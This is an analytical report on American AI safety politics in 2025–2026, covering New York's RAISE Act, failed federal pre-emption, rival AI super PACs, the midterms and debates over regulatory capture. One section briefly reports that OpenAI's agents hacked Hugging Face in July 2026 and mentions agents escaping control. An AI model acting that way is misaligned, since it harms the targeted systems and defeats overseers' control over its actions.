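By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, opponents of state AI laws were well organised. They had tried to get Congress to block such laws, and some had started a political fund to help elect friendlier politicians. The advocates' next big bill, in New York, had to get past this opposition.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

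Technology trade groups and investors opposed the bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it that June, saying that some definitions were too broad and that companies might face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then asked the legislature to replace most of the text with language from SB 53.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. A New York governor can sign a bill as passed once the legislature's leaders have promised to amend it. Hochul signed the June text on that basis, and the agreed changes followed in early 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

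| Provision | Passed in June 2025 and signed in December | Amended in 2026 | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Main duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Hochul, following SB 53 |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Hochul, following SB 53; industry had opposed the bill |
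| Safety plan | A written protocol, published with redactions | A published framework like California's | Hochul, following SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | No change: Bores and Gounardes kept their deadline, against 15 days in California |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul; Clark had criticised the fines |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Also a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Agreed in the negotiations; SB 53 has no such office |

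Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework, which is direct evidence that SB 53 shaped it. Advocates had sponsored SB 53, so their work in Sacramento also affected New York. The evidence that industry lobbying caused the cuts is circumstantial. Companies wanted a weaker law and got one, but Hochul might also have wanted two large states to have similar rules.

Three more state bills were under discussion in 2026: Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the independent checks that Wiener had removed from SB 53. SB 813 originally proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such certification, backed it. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.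 The evidence that advocates influenced SB 813 is circumstantial and rests on the match between the bill's design and what Fathom wanted. No such evidence was found for AB 1405 or SB 315.

### Attempts to block state laws

Pre-emption means a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Budget bills are exempt from the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement, so including the measure in one was the easiest way to pass it.

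Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. In late June he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt some laws on children's safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and moved to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July.

Four groups had fought the moratorium, for different reasons:

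- Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, feared that it would block laws on chatbots and social media. They also thought the compromise too weak, because it protected a state law only if the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.
- State officials were defending their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors signed another.
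- The music industry wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices.
- Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times.

Blackburn said the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She represented Nashville's musicians and had long worked on children's safety online. Her explanation is direct evidence that concern for children and performers affected the outcome. Catastrophic risk was not among her reasons. The evidence that state officials influenced the outcome is circumstantial but strong, because Republican governors could put pressure on Republican senators. The evidence that safety groups influenced it is also circumstantial, but weaker.

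The margin makes opposition to pre-emption look stronger than it was. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz voted to delete the moratorium, and senators who liked the idea had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail.

Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law. He told them to leave state child-safety laws alone but made no such exception for laws on frontier models, which suggests that child-safety groups had more influence on the White House than AI safety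 groups did.

The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft bill, was an attempt to have Congress itself pre-empt state AI laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still law when Americans voted that November.

### Two networks of election money

Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and can't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Leading the Future supports light regulation under a single national law that would override state laws.

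Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding possible allies in both parties. Such a fund can influence politicians without being spent, if they fear becoming its next target.

Almost all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the same amount again in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, bringing the four donors' total to $75 million. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* puts the committee's total receipts up to 14 October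 at just under $76 million, citing the committee's federal filing. The group had announced commitments of $140 million, but Brockman cancelled a second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Carson had led Americans for Responsible Innovation during the fight over the moratorium. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action, the network's central non-profit, had raised $80 million. Half of it came from Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, promised another $20 million in July.

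Anthropic barred Public First Action from using these gifts in elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for research and public education and spend other donors' money on campaigns.

Some of those other donors are anonymous, because a non-profit of this kind does not have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April that at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic had passed through Public First Action to its super PACs. Transformer covers AI from a viewpoint close to the safety movement's, so its criticism is more telling than an opponent's. The article noted that Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PAC, although an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, did not.

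Known donors to Public First's super PACs include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. The Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money and that several Anthropic employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter. Jacob Eliosoff, an effective altruist who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said in Curi (2026), *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he donated to reassure politicians who might otherwise keep quiet about AI for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

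Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against Leading the Future's two main affiliates. The Center alleges that the affiliates hid who received over 90% of their spending by paying it through new companies in Delaware.

### What they spent and who won

The totals are easy to get wrong because committees transfer money to each other before spending it on advertising. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million, including $47 million to other committees, and had bought no election advertising itself. Adding those transfers to the affiliates' advertising counts the same dollars twice. Relying on a single filing undercounts the spending. Public First (2026) reported paying out $4.4 million in the first half of the year,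 but that figure covers only one of the network's super PACs.

Tech Influence Watch avoids both errors by counting what super PACs spend for and against candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses its figures to put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million in 68 House and Senate races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals for the two networks, probably because it includes state races and other political spending.

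| | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future began advertising against him in December 2025, the month Hochul signed his bill, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher the following June.

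Industry money alone is a poor explanation for the defeat of Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, because his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. Leading the Future kept him out of Congress, but the seat went to Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future also lost support because of the defeat. The defeat set off the protests at OpenAI that led Brockman to withdraw his second gift, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. It also brought more safety donors into politics.

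Both networks had better results elsewhere. Public First helped Scott Wiener win a House seat in California and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law, win one in Colorado. Leading the Future backed far more winners, but many were in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry's largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

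The simplest way for a political group to get a good record is to back likely winners. A group that gives small sums to 50 popular incumbents will look more powerful than one that spends everything on a close race. In *Election results*, White combined AI and cryptocurrency money and found that it had met its goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But only 72% of the money was on the winning side, so the expensive contests went worse than the cheap ones.

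The November results also had broader causes. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Democrats won in places they had not won for decades, and some of Public First's candidates might have won without its help. The link between money and victory can also be weak. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), a website's tally of federal filings, finds that only 44% of $3.2 billion in outside spending on decided general-election races went to the winning side.

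The evidence that Bores lost because of Leading the Future's money is circumstantial, as is the evidence that Wiener and Rutinel, who both had their own records to run on, won because of Public First's. To show that the money changed a result, a researcher would need something like polls taken before and after an advertising campaign, along with similar races where nobody advertised.

Even a winning candidate may not vote as the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. The money may still help the industry, because access to a few senators can be enough to stop a bill that needs 60 votes. But the 60-vote requirement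 also makes pre-emption hard to pass outside a budget bill.

### The administration's attack on effective altruism

By September 2026 several members of the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism by name. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in February, during a dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned loudly about AI, and Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

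Forlini explains that the movement was a convenient target because of who its members were. In a 2024 survey, 70% of them leaned left, and they were mostly white, male and highly educated, with an average age of 32. An official can attack such a group without arguing about whether AI is dangerous. The campaign also had some basis in fact, since effective altruists had paid for much of the early work on AI policy and many worked at AI companies.

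But the fear of AI had spread far beyond effective altruism. A Politico poll from that time found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On election day, two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. These figures show that the attacks had not made the fear unpopular, but they don't prove that the attacks backfired, because other things were alarming people about AI that summer.

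Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, won the Senate race in Michigan after campaigning for a ban on superintelligent AI, which hardly any candidate for national office would have proposed in 2023. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so his victory does not show how much voters supported a ban.

The administration accepted parts of the advocates' programme. Hashim and Irwin report that in October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force ordered a study of AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and put Emil Michael in charge of setting up incident reporting.

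### How much the 2026 incidents explain

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and other incidents with AI agents followed. Hashim and Irwin think these incidents and the public's reaction did more than anything else to ruin Leading the Future's plans. They write for Transformer and may be inclined to see a safety issue as decisive.

The incidents cannot explain the earlier successes. The Senate had deleted the moratorium a year before the hack, and New York had finished amending the RAISE Act months before it. Gallup had also found in September 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development.

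The incidents explain the politics of late 2026 much better. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 and the federal guidance on agents that escape control both came within months of the hack. Officials who had thought loss of control was too speculative a basis for policy could now point to a company whose systems had been hacked.

Communities were fighting over data centres before the hack, and on election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water or noise rather than rogue AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe Democrats in several states who won by campaigning against data centres. AI safety groups benefited from this anger but had done little to cause it.

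OpenAI and Wiener both cited the hack when they called for changes to SB 53, which is direct evidence that the incidents increased their demand for regulation. The evidence for voters is circumstantial, because the polls did not separate fear of rogue agents from worries about jobs and data centres. The advocates' earlier work still affected how politicians responded, since SB 53 gave California a law to amend and the safety field had already developed tests for loss of control.

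## Did the advocacy serve AI companies or crowd out other harms?

Critics make two charges against AI safety advocacy. One is that strict rules protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from smaller rivals. The other is that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from bias, privacy and workers' rights. Either charge could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### How safety rules could protect large companies

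The economist George Stigler, who popularized the theory of regulatory capture, thought regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts. AI looks especially prone to capture because it changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

The simplest way a safety rule could help a large company is by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A licensing requirement is even harder on a newcomer, which has to wait for permission before it can earn anything. Deborah Raji objected to licensing on this basis in 2023.

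Large companies can also help write technical standards, which lets them propose what they already do. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) notes that industry has great influence in the bodies that draft these standards, where consumer and civil society groups often go unheard. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), report a former congressional staffer's view that large companies may want their existing practices made law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

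### Ties between funders and companies

Critics can point to a possible motive in Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic and their foundation's $30 million gift to OpenAI's non-profit. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had a personal tie closer to the drafting of a rule. VentureBeat reports that until the end of 2023 he belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. That autumn, according to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House drafts of an executive order that would regulate Anthropic. This was a conflict of interest even if Matheny never acted on it.

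Such ties did not always help the companies. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. VentureBeat notes that all the board members from outside the company had connections to effective altruism.

The charge of financial bias is more convincing when applied to the movement's budget than to anyone's personal wealth. The field may receive much more money once two AI companies go public, so grantees have a reason to want those companies to do well, even if no donor tells them what to say. We found no evidence that this has changed any advocate's position on a law.

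### Who opposed the laws and whom they exempt

If safety laws protected the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed them.

| Measure | Leading companies' position | Developers that escape the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to avoid or narrow them | Those whose models use less than 10^25 FLOP have lighter duties |
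| Federal licensing, proposed in 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive asked for it; an Anthropic co-founder was wary | Those with simpler models, except for high-risk uses |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version | Those that spend less than $100 million on a model's computing, with a lower limit for modified models |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI opposed it | Those with revenue of $500 million or less |
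| RAISE Act, amended in 2026 | Trade groups opposed it; an Anthropic co-founder criticised the first version | Those with revenue of $500 million or less |

Only the licensing proposal fits the theory well, and Congress did not adopt it. The other measures put most of the burden on the companies they supposedly protect. SB 53 would spare the $50 million company in the example above nearly all the cost. A threshold can still discourage growth, because a company whose revenue passed $500 million would suddenly have to spend 2% of it on compliance, but that is a small obstacle for a firm of that size.

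The companies' opposition is good evidence, since they know their own costs, but it is not conclusive, because a company might oppose a rule even if it would hurt its rivals more. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

Accusing safety advocates of serving large companies can itself serve a business interest. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and their examples include statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders later helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that fought state AI laws. Former staff of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory have led much of the industry's campaign against such laws, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

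Anthropic is a partial exception. It supported SB 53 partly because the law would hold competitors to practices Anthropic already followed, and in 2026 it became the largest known donor to the advocates' election network. The evidence that safety advocacy helped Anthropic against its rivals is circumstantial. We found no evidence that the laws advocates won have protected the leading companies as a group.

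### Two studies of corporate influence

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei, a fellow at RAND, conducted the 17 interviews for the paper he wrote with colleagues. The interviewees included a serving congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

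Most interviewees feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them played down the concern. One said developers' products were not yet commercially successful, which is less true now than in early 2024. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

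The interviewees' main concern was agenda-setting, raised in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy, raised in 13. Some worried that Anthropic's scaling policy and the companies' promises to the White House would set the terms of later laws. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice did later build on such policies. This concern is the study's best support for the charge against safety advocates, because ARC Evals had inspired Anthropic's policy.

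Wei and colleagues interviewed a small, non-random sample and studied only corporate influence on American policy, so the interviews can't show whether philanthropic advocates helped the companies.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader concept of capture. It lists 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing laws.

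These counts do not measure how common capture is, as the researchers say. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing capture, and in 3% of the 75 taken from Reuters. The team also says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

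Birhane and colleagues grouped the justifications for capture in the articles into 11 narratives. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the 11 concerns extinction or catastrophe, although one of the periods they searched included the Bletchley summit. The companies in these articles mostly wanted less regulation, and fear of catastrophe is a poor argument for that. Some critics would still count warnings about superintelligence as exaggeration, which is on the list of mechanisms.

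### The charge of distraction

Raji said in June 2023 that the "sci-fi narrative" about AI distracts from problems people could start solving immediately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has also criticized the focus on extinction. An editorial in the journal Nature that same month urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

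This criticism can be right even if catastrophe is possible. Committees have time for only so many hearings, and an aide working on runaway AI has less time for software that rejects job applicants. Companies may also prefer that lawmakers focus on catastrophe, because a rule about future models costs them less today than a rule about products they already sell. The political scientist Ian Bremmer told VentureBeat that anyone who thinks an apocalypse could happen will naturally treat all other risks as trivial.

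AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) offers a moderate version of the crowding-out argument. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the wider dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Ethics researchers complain that the safety side has more money, recruits students more effectively and places more sympathisers in influential jobs. Some on the safety side deny the imbalance, or doubt that attention to one risk takes attention away from another. The two sides support many of the same policies.

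### Did the AI Act turn away from people?

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the safety movement has already changed the AI Act. He reads "safety" in the April 2021 draft as mostly the safety of people, but argues that by December 2023 it meant the safety of AI and people were secondary. His evidence for the later meaning is one sentence in a European Parliament press release about the deal. That sentence also promises that AI will respect fundamental rights and democracy.

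The legal texts do not support his claim. The first specific objective the Commission listed in 2021 was already that AI systems should be "safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights". The purpose clause of the final Act, which Birhane and colleagues quote, includes the aim of "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" and also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

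The Act also gained protections for individuals during the negotiations. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions. The right to an explanation was meant for cases like Deepak P.'s own example of a job applicant whom an AI rejects for reasons linked to race or gender, and who cannot find out why.

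The Code of Practice would have been a better example for him, because its drafters made large-scale discrimination an optional risk. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk may explain that change.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether such narratives distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

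The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed ratings compared with the control group. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it for the number of hypotheses they tested. A value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
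|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not measured | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

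The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently reducing their concern about present harms. They increased that concern in the first study. In the second, it fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. That fall would support the critics, but it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also thought immediate harms were more within AI's capabilities, and more likely, than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

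This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments cannot show how years of news coverage might affect people's worries.

### What legislators paid attention to

A voter can worry about both biased hiring and extinction, but a committee chair has to choose which one to hold a hearing on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

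Some testimony supports the critics. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen researchers said that staff funded by Open Philanthropy were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. The researchers knew the field, but they already opposed this focus, and some spoke anonymously.

Many politicians were not so easily distracted from other harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords called fears of an apocalypse exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. In 2024, while co-chairing the US House's AI task force, he told Politico he would need to know what the threat was before legislating.

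US policy also suggests that safety advocacy did not crowd out other harms. Most sections of Biden's order dealt with subjects other than safety and security. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Trump's pre-emption plan exempted child-safety laws but not laws on frontier models.

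Governments have nevertheless scaled back work on discrimination since 2025. The British and American institutes dropped it but kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks. The EU postponed its rules on uses such as recruitment, but not those on general-purpose models. Critics had predicted this pattern, but other causes explain it at least as well. The Trump administration was hostile to work on discrimination for its own reasons, and the EU acted after companies had complained for months about costs.

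The evidence that safety advocacy crowded out attention to other harms is circumstantial. A count of the hearings, bills and staff hours devoted to discrimination before and after 2023 would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Disclosure

The public has a right to know who pays the people advising its legislators, whether or not either charge is true. Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence in Washington overstates the secrecy, since Open Philanthropy had written publicly about its fellowship. But the Senate's disclosure form would have listed Horizon as the source of the fellows' pay, and a voter would have had to know where else to look to find that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon.

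Technology companies also pay for government staff. Wei and colleagues cite a Politico report that Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff who worked on AI, and one expert they interviewed said some government posts have no public funding or depend on outside money. A disclosure rule that covered only effective altruists would miss this corporate funding.

Research on influence has the same problem. Wei and colleagues write that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for their study, but they don't name the donors. RAND had received millions from Open Philanthropy for AI work the year before, so readers can't tell whether a safety funder helped pay for a study of the industry's influence. Birhane and colleagues name their funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group, so readers can take into account that these donors often support critics of technology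 companies.

Most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much to limit companies' influence. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, though another praised American laws that require lobbyists and foreign agents to register. Disclosure can also hurt advocates, because officials who dislike effective altruism could use a funder's name to dismiss good advice. But officials cannot judge a conflict of interest they do not know about. A useful rule would require disclosure of each fellow's original funder, the funder's holdings in AI companies, and any draft text that outsiders gave the government. It would apply equally to companies and philanthropies, and the published drafts would help settle many disputes about who influenced AI laws.
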